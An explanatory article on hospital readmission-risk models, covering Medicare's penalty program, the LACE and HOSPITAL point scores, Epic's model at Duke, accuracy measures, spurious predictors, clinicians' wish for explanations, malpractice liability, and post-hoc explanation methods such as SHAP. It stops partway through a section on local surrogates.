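# Uninterpretable Models in Clinical Decisions: Readmission-Risk Prediction and the Demand for Patient-Level Reasons

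## How hospitals predict readmission, and how a prediction can mislead

Readmission-risk prediction uses a statistical model to estimate, for each patient about to leave hospital, the chance of an unplanned return within a set time, usually 30 days. Hospitals use this estimate, called a *risk score*, to decide who gets extra help around discharge. Some models add up points, which a nurse could do on paper. Others are neural networks with hundreds of inputs, and nobody at the bedside can tell why one patient scored high and another low. Clinicians and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some want an explanation for every score, some want only models that a person can read, and others would rely on careful testing whether or not anyone can explain the result.

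A *30-day readmission* is an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The definition with the largest financial stakes comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and some disabled people. CMS's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program counts a return to the same or another acute care hospital, whatever the main diagnosis for the second stay, but excludes some planned stays.

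Such readmissions affect 18% of Medicare patients and cost more than $17 billion a year, according to Donzé, Williams and colleagues (2016) in *International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*. Hospitals cannot give every patient extra help after discharge because it takes staff time. Clinicians are also poor at guessing who will come back, a finding that *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization* gives as a reason for using a model.

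### The Medicare penalty

American hospitals also have a financial reason to predict readmissions. Since October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, created by the Affordable Care Act, has cut Medicare payments to hospitals with too many of them. The program covers six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. For each, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) computes an excess readmission ratio, the hospital's predicted rate of unplanned readmission divided by the rate expected for patients like its own. Since fiscal 2019, CMS has judged each hospital against others with a similar share of patients who have both Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes.

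CMS calculates the cut as a weighted average across the six measures and caps it at 3%. It applies the cut to the base payment for every traditional Medicare discharge that year, including patients admitted for reasons the measures don't cover.

The penalty can be much larger than the cost of the extra readmissions. In a 2018 example from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, a hospital expects 20 readmissions for a condition and has 22 after adjustment. At $10,000 an admission, the two extra readmissions cost $20,000. But the formula cuts payments for all initial admissions for that condition by the percentage excess, here 10%. If a fifth of patients nationally are readmitted, the hospital had about 100 initial admissions, for which it was paid $1 million, so the penalty is $100,000.

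For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, Medicare is penalizing 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, up from 78% the year before (Parduhn, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, 2026). These figures are the first to include patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the program. CMS also now uses two years of data instead of three (regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile). Most cuts are small. In fiscal 2026, 70.1% of hospitals faced a penalty below 1% (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*), and 8.1% faced 1% or more (Advisory Board, *Charted*, 2025). The average penalty was about a third of one percent, or about $330,000 on $100 million of base payments, compared with $3 million at the cap.

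CMS does this calculation afterwards from its own claims data and does not use patient-level risk scores. Hospitals adopt these scores hoping to lower their readmission rates.

### From the health record to the discharge plan

Duke University Health System runs three hospitals in North Carolina. Its first readmission model needed data that arrived only after the patient had gone home, too late for the ward team to act on it. In November 2017 Duke switched to a model from Epic that was built into its electronic health record. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened after the switch.

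Every four hours during a stay, the software recalculates a 0-to-100 score from the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, orders and earlier use of the hospital. Doctors and case managers (the staff who arrange home care, equipment and transport) see the score as a column on their patient lists, colored red, yellow or green.

Duke's teams estimated that they had enough staff to do something extra for a quarter of discharges, so they marked the top quarter of scores red, which put the threshold at 21. A red score therefore means that a patient is at higher risk than most others at Duke, but most red patients were not readmitted. The readmission rate was 22% to 25% for red patients and 10% to 12% for all adults.

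Duke expected the doctor and the case manager to discuss every red patient on general medicine. The discussion could lead to a pharmacist's check of the medication list before discharge, or to intensive case management, a clinic visit within seven days or a phone call within 48 hours afterward. *Impact of Pharmacist Involvement on Telehealth Transitional Care Management* describes a program at Atrium Health Cabarrus, another North Carolina hospital, where a nurse contacted patients at moderate to high risk after they were discharged and referred those with risky medications to a pharmacist, who worked by telehealth.

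The number alone doesn't determine what to do in either place. A case manager who sees a red 30 still has to work out whether the patient needs a ride to the clinic, fewer medications, or something the hospital cannot provide.

### Point scores and machine learning

Hospitals used point scores before they had software of this kind, and many still do. The two most common scores are named after their inputs.

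| Score | Input | Points |
|---|---|---|
| LACE | **L**ength of stay | 0 for under a day; 1, 2 or 3 for that many days; 4 for 4–6 days; 5 for 7–13; 7 for 14 or more |
| LACE | **A**cute (emergency) admission | 3 |
| LACE | **C**omorbidity, on the Charlson index | 0 to 3 as counted; 5 for 4 or more |
| LACE | **E**mergency department visits in the previous 6 months | 1 each, up to 4 |
| HOSPITAL | **H**emoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 |
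| HOSPITAL | Discharge from an **O**ncology service | 2 |
| HOSPITAL | **S**odium below 135 mmol/L at discharge | 1 |
| HOSPITAL | Any **P**rocedure during the stay | 1 |
| HOSPITAL | **I**ndex admission **T**ype: urgent or emergency | 1 |
| HOSPITAL | **A**dmissions in the previous year | 0 for 0–1; 2 for 2–5; 5 for more than 5 |
| HOSPITAL | **L**ength of stay of 5 days or more | 2 |

The LACE index estimates a patient's risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. It comes from *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death or unplanned readmission* (van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues, 2010), a study of 4,812 patients at 11 Ontario hospitals. The researchers began with 48 variables and kept four after fitting a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. They then turned the weights into points by dividing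 each weight by the smallest one and rounding. The risk for a given total is 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × points)), where a and b are constants from the regression. The risk rises from 2.0% at 0 points to 43.7% at 19.

The HOSPITAL score predicts a narrower set of readmissions, those that an algorithm classifies as potentially avoidable based on diagnosis codes. Donzé and colleagues tested it on 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in four countries. Of patients with 0 to 4 points, 5.8% had a potentially avoidable readmission, compared with 11.9% of those with 5 or 6 points and 22.8% of those with 7 or more.

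An invented patient has heart failure, which counts 2 on the Charlson index of chronic illness. He arrives as an emergency, has a CT scan, stays five days and goes home with a hemoglobin of 11. He has been to the emergency department once in the past six months and has not been admitted in the past year. He scores 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points on LACE, a 12.2% risk, and hospitals usually label scores of 10 or more "high". He scores 5 on HOSPITAL, which is "intermediate", with a risk of about 12%. The labels differ although the percentages nearly match, and the percentages refer to different outcomes. Anyone with the table can see these differences and recalculate the scores.

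Electronic records made much larger models possible. Morgan, Bame and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Machine Learning vs Standard Prediction Rules for Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, considered more than 8,000 variables from three Maryland hospitals and kept 382. Their model, the Baltimore score, combines two methods. *Boosted trees* are long series of small decision trees, each of which splits patients by simple questions and corrects errors left by the trees before it. A *neural network* passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, so each input can affect the result by many paths. The Baltimore score ranked patients better than LACE or HOSPITAL at the same hospitals, where it had also been trained. Its output was a rank between 0 and 1, which could place a patient in the top tenth, for example, but did not give that patient's risk. Developers have since tried language models,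 which are neural networks trained on text and can take doctors' and nurses' notes as input.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Three measures recur in this literature, and an invented example shows how they differ. A hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and 90 of them return within 30 days. Staff have time for 100, so they flag the 100 highest scores. Of those 100, 25 come back. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

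The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 25%. Picking 100 patients at random would have found about nine who returned, so the score finds nearly three times as many. But 75 of the flagged patients receive help although they were not coming back, and the score misses 65 of the 90 who were. The *sensitivity* is the share of returning patients who were flagged, here 25 of 90, or 28%. Flagging fewer patients raises the positive predictive value and lowers the sensitivity. When Morgan and colleagues flagged the top tenth of patients, 37.5% of them returned, and they accounted for 28% of all readmissions. For the top twentieth, the figures were 43.1% and 16%.

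*AUC*, which some papers call the C statistic, measures how well a model's scores rank patients by risk, without using a cutoff. Pairing each of the 90 patients who returned with each of the 910 who did not gives 81,900 pairs. If the returning patient has the higher score in 57,330 of them, the AUC is 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. At Duke, the AUC was 0.716 to 0.760 for all adults and 0.676 to 0.695 on general medicine, where staff were using the score.

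*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If the 100 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 25% and about 25 of them were readmitted, the model was well calibrated for them. Doubling every prediction would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC would not change and staff would flag the same 100 people, but their average predicted risk would be 50%, twice the observed rate. This error does little harm when staff use the score only to rank patients, but it does more when a doctor quotes the number to a patient or a hospital acts on everyone above a fixed percentage.

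A model that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index and SQLape* (Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model and the two others on more than 23,000 records from a Swiss hospital. All three failed a standard calibration test, though with that many records the test also picks up small errors.

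A score can also predict readmission reasonably well on average but be useless for a particular group. *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance* reports on 467 admissions of patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics. The mean Epic score at discharge was 17.2 for those with an unplanned readmission and 16.8 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of the readmissions were due to the infection or to side effects of the drugs.

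None of the three measures shows whether a readmission was preventable. Gallagher and colleagues cite an estimate that about 27% of readmissions are. If that rate held for the 25 flagged patients who were readmitted in the example, the hospital would be helping 100 people to reach about seven whose readmission it could have prevented.

### Black boxes and spurious predictors

A *black-box model* is one that turns inputs into a score in a way a person cannot follow. The Baltimore score is a black box because it is so complex that even someone with all of the code could not trace its 382 inputs through the trees and the network. Epic's model at Duke was a black box because it was proprietary. It is a regression, much the same kind of model as LACE, and a clinician could read it if Epic published the weights. Epic did not allow the Duke team to list the variables, and had them blurred in the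 published screenshot. Hwang and colleagues later published the 27 inputs of the version they tested, but not everything another team would need to reproduce its scores.

LACE and HOSPITAL are *interpretable models*, meaning that people can read and check the models' own terms. For a black box, people usually rely instead on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training. This is often an *attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Because the explanation comes from a separate method, it can be wrong about the model.

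One reason to look inside a model is to find *spurious predictors*, inputs that predict the outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold, or would mislead, where the hospital uses the score. The standard example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively. An input can also predict the outcome reliably without causing it. Donzé and colleagues warn against treating their score as a list of things to fix. Low hemoglobin predicts readmission, but they do not presume that a transfusion would lower the risk.

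Readmission data produce spurious predictors in several ways. The clearest example is death, because a patient who has died cannot return. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with an advanced illness die at home within a month and 15 of the other 60 are readmitted. A model trained only on readmissions would estimate this group's risk at 15%, no higher than that of an ordinary medical ward, although 40% of the group died and a quarter of the survivors came back. Deaths outside the hospital can therefore make a deadlier illness look safer. For this reason, van Walraven and colleagues counted deaths and readmissions together. Deaths were only 36 of their 385 outcomes, but LACE ranked patients by risk of death (0.793) better than by risk of readmission (0.679), so excluding deaths would have removed some of the patients the score identified best.

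Returns to other hospitals cause a similar error. Duke's team could see only readmissions to Duke's own three hospitals, and Donzé and colleagues counted only returns to the same center, whereas Medicare also counts returns to other hospitals. In data with this gap, a patient who lives an hour away and returns to a nearer hospital appears not to have been readmitted, so a model that uses home addresses will score distant patients as low-risk. Filling the gap takes extra effort or access to more data. Van Walraven and colleagues contacted patients or their families a month after discharge, and Morgan and colleagues used a regional exchange that records admissions across Maryland, Delaware and the Washington area.

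Planned care can cause the opposite error. Someone on chemotherapy may have the next stay booked before leaving, and if the data count that stay as a readmission, successful treatment looks like a failed discharge. Cancer then strongly predicts returns that nobody wants to prevent, and case managers spend time on patients whose return was already planned. Morgan and colleagues excluded scheduled chemotherapy, and the algorithm behind HOSPITAL classes such stays as unavoidable. An oncology discharge still adds two points to the HOSPITAL score, so booked stays don't fully explain cancer patients' extra risk. A hospital that trains a model on every return, planned or not, can't separate that extra risk from the effect of scheduled treatment.

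Orders and tests reflect the doctor's judgment as well as the patient's condition. One input to Epic's model was whether anyone had ordered an electrocardiogram. Where doctors order one only when they are worried about a patient's heart, the order indicates that concern. At Duke, nearly every inpatient gets one, so Gallagher and colleagues suspected that the input contributed little there.

Missing results have the same effect, but it is harder to see. Robinson and Hudali (2017), in *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission*, studied an Illinois hospital that measured hemoglobin on the day of discharge in only about a tenth of patients, and they entered the missing values as normal. In their data, about 6% of patients who did not return had low hemoglobin, compared with 56% in the nine-hospital study, which accepted the last result from any day of the stay. The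 patients differed too, but most of the gap must come from who got a blood test and when. A point for low hemoglobin therefore meant that a patient was anemic in the nine-hospital study, but something closer to "anemic and tested on the day of discharge" in the Illinois study.

Past use of care is the hardest of these to judge. All the scores use it. LACE counts emergency visits, HOSPITAL counts earlier admissions, and Epic's model includes both, plus whether the patient has a future appointment. People use hospitals more when they are sicker, but they also use the emergency department more when they have no regular doctor, and less when they have no transport or fear the bill. If two patients are equally ill but one stayed away because care was hard to reach, that patient can get a lower score. The review *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* raises the related concern that LACE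 may underestimate risk in older people because it leaves out social support, depression and whether patients take their medication. Reading the model helps less here than in the asthma case, because "no emergency visits, lower risk" looks sensible to almost any clinician and is correct for many patients.

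## Why clinicians and hospitals ask for a reason for each patient's score

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US physicians, wants doctors to get reasons along with scores. In June 2025 its delegates resolved that clinical AI tools should be explainable, with only rare exceptions, according to Robeznieks (2025) in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*. A year later they resolved to promote explainability "so physicians have sufficient information to make sound clinical decisions", according to Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

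People want these reasons for different purposes. A doctor at Duke who sees an unexpected red score might want a reason to help check the score, decide how to respond, justify that decision to the patient or a colleague, or defend it later in court. A hospital committee deciding whether to install the model wants reasons too. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

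### Checking the score against the patient

A ward doctor knows things about a patient that may not be in the model. Perhaps the patient's daughter has just moved in to help. If the model has no input for help at home, the doctor can reasonably estimate a slightly lower risk than the score. If it has one and the record is up to date, lowering the estimate would count her help twice. A doctor who sees only the score can't tell whether to adjust it.

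Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues asked clinicians about situations like this in *What Clinicians Want* (2019), before hospitals had many such tools. They interviewed six intensive care staff and four emergency staff at a children's hospital in Toronto for 45 to 60 minutes each. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency staff imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

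The clinicians repeatedly asked which inputs had produced the result so they could compare it with their own judgment, especially when the two disagreed. A junior intensive care doctor said a bare number would carry less weight than one whose meaning was clear. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history, and would accept a less accurate model if they could see why it fell short. Some needed less explanation, including one senior clinician who assumed that if something was on a computer, "somebody had already figured it out".

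Ten people from one hospital, most already familiar with machine learning, can show what clinicians mean when they ask for reasons, but not how common each wish is. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports how common such wishes were, though among only 23 health professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. The tool in that study advised whether to admit a patient. 87% wanted to know which features contributed to the advice, and 96% wanted to know how uncertain it was.

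The researchers then showed them five invented patients with a score alone and five more with a score and an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly change their trust in the model, satisfaction with it or sense of understanding it. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect, but people can want an explanation without benefiting from it.

A reason that helps a clinician check a score can be short. It would list the few inputs that most raised or lowered the patient's score, and any important facts the model did not have. It also has to accurately reflect how the model produced the score, and the clinician has to keep reading it. A participant in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, a 2026 study of surgeons and oncologists, worried that people who work with a model every day will question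 it less over time.

### Reasons for a score, causes and grounds for action

A hypothetical patient with heart failure had nineteen hospital admissions last year. They add five points to her HOSPITAL score, and would probably rank high among a machine-learning model's inputs too. Citing those admissions correctly explains her score, but no one can change them because they are in the past.

The admissions probably won't be what brings her back, either. Suppose two doctors have prescribed her the same water pill under different names, and she takes both, becomes dehydrated and faints. The double prescription causes her readmissions, but the model may have no input that captures it. A case manager who discovers it can ask a pharmacist to get one prescription canceled before she goes home. If she were returning because her heart was failing despite the best treatment, knowing the cause would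 do little to help the case manager prevent the next admission.

A reason for a prediction is a fact about the model (a certain input raised the score), while a cause is a fact about the patient without which she would have been less likely to return. Staff usually have grounds to act when they can change a cause in time, but good evidence that a program helps patients like her can also be enough, even if nobody knows why each of them comes back. For example, if a trial showed that phone calls prevent readmissions, a hospital could call everyone with a red score without needing a reason for each score.

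The kind of model hospitals use supplies only the reason for its prediction. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) therefore covers only models built to minimize prediction error and excludes those built to test causal theories.

An example in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk of reading a predictive reason as advice. The paper's model gave a ward patient a high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. One explanation listed changes to the inputs that would have put the score below the high-risk threshold: a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. Patients generally get more oxygen because they are struggling to breathe, so turning it down would lower the score but could harm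 the patient.

Tonekaboni and colleagues give a milder example. A model may rely heavily on age, but highlighting age does not help if staff would do the same thing for patients of every age.

Some inputs to readmission models are more useful because staff can change them. Epic's model, for example, includes whether the patient has a future appointment, and a case manager can book one. But the model shows only that patients without appointments return more or less often. It would take a trial to find out whether booking one lowers the risk. To choose an action, staff need to know what is going wrong for this patient and what tends to fix it. They often learn what is going wrong by asking the patient.

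What clinicians need from an explanation also depends on their job. Barda and colleagues held focus groups with pediatric intensive care staff. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, the physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition, while the nurses wanted something they could act on directly.

### Justifying a decision to patients and colleagues

The Toronto clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed saw explainability mainly as a way to justify their own decisions. In readmission work, a case manager may have to persuade a pharmacist to spend half an hour with one patient instead of another. A red score is a weaker argument than "his sodium is low and this is his fourth admission since spring", because the pharmacist can check both of those facts and would take them seriously without the model. The clinicians also wanted the model's inputs to fit established medical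 evidence. A senior emergency clinician said that if the model departed from the current protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous".

A reason that persuades a colleague may still misdescribe the model. Low sodium could be a good reason to help the patient even if the model scored him high mainly because of his address. The pharmacist's time would be well spent, but citing low sodium would hide a fault in the model that affects other patients. Someone who only needs to justify the decision has little reason to notice that fault.

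When a doctor talks with a patient, the aim is a decision they can discuss. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) proposes judging an AI system by whether the patient can understand the proposal, influence it and see how to revisit it later. It also warns that a precise score or a fluent explanation can end the discussion too early. If a doctor tells the woman with nineteen admissions that her risk of readmission is 30% because of her earlier stays, she has no obvious reply. If the doctor asks what happened after she last went home, she may mention the two water pills.

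Patients need a reason in plain language that connects their risk to a choice, such as whether to accept a clinic visit within a week, rather than a ranked list of inputs with decimal weights.

### Malpractice when a clinician follows or overrides a score

According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US malpractice law generally holds physicians liable for negligence even when AI is involved, though hospitals may share the liability. Contracts can reinforce this. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which the court relied on a software license that gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting heart scans. A doctor may therefore be held responsible for a decision influenced by a score without having seen how the model produced that score.

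Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford found that AI had seldom appeared in legal decisions, so they analyzed more than 800 injury lawsuits involving AI or conventional software, in health care and elsewhere, according to Stanford Medicine. They called the signals from these cases "somewhat faint" in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024).

Physicians are generally safe from liability if they follow the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would do. According to a legal analysis quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the legally safest way to use medical AI is therefore to confirm what the doctor already planned. Using a readmission score only for confirmation would waste it, because it is most useful when it identifies a patient nobody was worried about.

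Jurors may disagree with legal scholars about the liability risk of following AI treatment advice. Researchers led by Kevin Tobia of Georgetown University gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios about such advice. They concluded that following unusual advice is in some circumstances less risky than the scholars had argued, according to HealthExec's *Liability for following AI treatment recommendations not so clear-cut*.

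Clinicians appear to face more legal risk when they override a correct warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description did not mention AI. That share was half when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

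Information about the AI's error rate changed the result. Some participants in the group where both had missed the bleed also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, and only a third of them sided with the patient.

The same research group then varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing that result and again afterward. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that fear of blame leads radiologists to agree with the AI, and that patients get unnecessary tests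 as a result.

These results apply only partly to readmission. In both experiments, the scan showed a bleed. Most patients with a readmission risk of 25% do not return, so a doctor who gives one of them no extra help has not missed a finding in the same sense. A jury might still react badly to a red score in the record of a patient who went home, got no follow-up call and died. The defensive response would be to call every patient with a red score. Each call takes little time, but together they would use up the staff hours that the score is meant to ration.

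The most useful reason in court is probably one the doctor wrote down at the time, in a note recording the score, what the doctor knew that was not in the model's inputs, and the decision. An attribution could help the doctor write that note, but it could also hurt the doctor's defense if it listed a low sodium that nobody followed up. Neither experiment compared an explained AI finding with an unexplained one. A second reading by the doctor lowered blame, and so did error rates, which describe the tool's performance over many patients.

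### Approving a score for the whole hospital

A committee deciding whether to install a score isn't assessing a particular patient, so it needs to know which inputs matter across all patients, how the developers counted deaths and planned stays, and how well the score works in the hospital's own population. Barda and colleagues call an explanation of the whole model "global", as opposed to an explanation of a single prediction. A committee may also want to read explanations for a sample of patients to look for anything odd.

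The AMA's 2025 policy could serve as a checklist for such a committee, though it binds no hospital. It requires that explanations be "interpretable and actionable" by a qualified person, and that an independent body such as a regulator or specialty society, not the developer, judge whether a tool qualifies. Explainability cannot replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomized trials, and the few tools without explanations need safety and efficacy data before adoption. The policy also does not accept intellectual property as a sufficient reason to withhold an explanation. Epic relied on that kind of protection when it kept the Duke team from publishing its model's variables.

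The phrase "interpretable and actionable" combines two of the purposes above, and a score can meet one without the other. A nurse can read every term of the HOSPITAL score but can't act on "nineteen admissions last year." Taken literally, the policy could rule out a score that anyone can recalculate by hand.

### What clinicians reported in 2026

The Toronto clinicians were imagining tools they did not have, but Singapore General Hospital has used a model called CARES-ML since 2023. Before surgery, it estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of the operation and of spending more than 24 hours in intensive care. In *Singapore General Hospital assesses patients' surgery risk using predictive AI*, Ang lists its inputs as the patient's medical history, a physical status grade and results from tests such as X-rays and blood work.

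Thai (2026) reports interviews, held between February and August 2025, with 27 nurses and other clinicians who had used the model at the hospital's pre-admission center. They considered it promising for ambiguous cases but saw little benefit in routine ones. They trusted the model less because its inputs were opaque and there was little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. They also found its outputs generic and had no clear instructions for acting on a given result. Staff were unsure whose job it was to act on the score.

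Showing how much each input contributed to a patient's CARES-ML score would address the complaint about opaque inputs, but it would not show a nurse what to do about a high score or who should do it. Clinicians interviewed about VOCAL-Penn, a surgical risk score for people with cirrhosis, also named transparency as one of several requirements. *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* lists it with efficiency, accessibility, accuracy and generalizability.

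Brown and colleagues asked which kind of explanation clinicians value most. They recruited nurses and physicians from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and University of Chicago health systems. Of 62 people who began the survey, 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. The model was a neural network that used 55 inputs to estimate a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers had trained it on 284,302 Chicago admissions.

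Each participant saw five patients the model had flagged as high-risk and ranked the five features they thought most indicated that risk. They then saw three explanations in random order and could change the ranking after each one. They also rated, from −2 to +2, whether each explanation had increased their trust in the predictions and their understanding of the model.

| Explanation | What it gives the clinician | Increased trust | Increased understanding of the model | Features re-ranked, out of five |
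|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much each input raised or lowered the score | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the inputs that would bring the score below the threshold | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rule-based | Conditions that are enough to keep the score above the threshold | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on all three measures, though by small margins. In a final questionnaire, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, and 30 preferred a short attribution to a full one. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them than before, while nurses' ratings did not change.

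These results are good evidence that clinicians like attributions but poor evidence that attributions help, because no case contained a deliberately wrong prediction. The researchers started with five real patients from the high-risk end of the training data, altered some measurements to raise the risk further, and had a clinician confirm that each case looked realistic and high-risk. The resulting patients were synthetic, so they had no outcomes to compare with the predictions. An explanation that increased trust in any model, good or bad, would have done just as well on this test. Brown and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong.

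Their measure of influence is similarly limited because it counted changes in how participants ranked the patient's features, and participants did not choose a treatment. The study therefore does little to support the researchers' suggestion that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions.

### The comparison with laboratory tests

Doctors often act on results they can't explain. Few could describe the chemistry of a blood sodium test, and they prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. If researchers have shown that a risk score works, it may seem unfair to also demand a reason for each patient's score.

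The AMA council report behind the 2025 policy argues in reply that when an algorithm is not explainable, the clinician's training and expertise play no part in the decision. In the AMA's summary, clinicians may feel compelled to act on information without knowing its source or being able to assess its accuracy. This doesn't answer the objection on its own, because most doctors can't trace how a sodium test works either.

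Clinicians know what a blood sodium test measures and what to do about a low result. They also know that blood drawn from an arm with a drip running can give a false result, and they can repeat the test. With a readmission score, they may not know what it measures, what could make it wrong, how to check it, or what to do about a high one. Readmission also depends partly on how the hospital arranges discharges, so the same score can mean different things at two hospitals.

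Much of the missing knowledge is general, however. Good documentation and testing at the hospital could show a doctor what the score measures, where it fails and what to do when it is high, without a separate reason for each patient. They would not show the doctor how to adjust one patient's score because a daughter has just moved in. A sodium result usually gives the doctor new information, whereas a readmission score recombines information from a chart the doctor may already have read. To avoid counting the same facts twice, the doctor needs to know which of them went into the score and how much each one affected it for this patient.

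## The case for explaining a black-box model after training

Post-hoc explanation shows a doctor how much each fact in the chart counted toward a patient's score, without changing the model. The hospital can therefore choose whichever model predicts best, however complicated, and add the explanations afterward. Staff could then have both the Baltimore score's better ranking and a reason for each score.

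Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because people can read it. Nobody can read a complex model, so explaining it requires a second, simpler model that approximates it. The approximation only has to hold for the patient the doctor is asking about. Five or six of the Baltimore score's 382 inputs may account for most of that patient's score, even though no short formula could summarize how the score treats every patient.

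The approach can also work on models whose owners keep them secret. Some of the most popular methods only need to run the model on altered copies of a patient's record and compare the scores. Duke could have explained Epic's scores this way without seeing the model's weights, if the software had let it submit altered records.

Researchers have explained several readmission models after training. *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients* covers people with diabetes and heart failure. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, had the most influence on its model overall, and a chart for one high-risk patient shows how far each input moved the risk up or down from the average. In *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, earlier hospital and emergency visits were among the main drivers, which matched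 clinical intuition. Both papers used an attribution method called SHAP.

### How SHAP divides a score among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The model's inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the patient's score and the model's average prediction.

A hypothetical model predicts a 9% readmission risk on average, but 30% for a patient with frequent prior admissions and low albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness. Given only the admissions, it would predict 20%, and given only the albumin, 13%. Separately, the two findings add 11 and 4 points, or 15 in total, but together they add 21. SHAP divides the extra 6 points by adding the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes.

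| Order | Admissions add | Low albumin adds |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions first | 20 − 9 = 11 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Albumin first | 30 − 13 = 17 | 13 − 9 = 4 |
| Average | 14 | 7 |

The explanation starts from the average of 9% and adds 14 points for admissions and 7 for albumin, for a total of 30%. Each finding's points are its separate effect plus half of the extra 6 points.

For a model with M inputs, the attribution for input i is

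φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the model's average prediction given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value formula gives additive attributions with three properties. The attributions and the average prediction add up to the patient's score. An input that is missing for the patient has an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution doesn't fall.

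The proof covers how to divide the values of f(S), but the software still has to find those values. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software usually fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. It also can't try every group of inputs, since the Baltimore score's 382 inputs form about 10^115 groups. SHAP therefore relies on approximations, which assume that the inputs are independent (*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, 2022).

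### Local surrogates, counterfactuals and rules

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that approximates the black box for patients similar to the one in question. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the black box on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original record. The weight on each input serves as the explanation.

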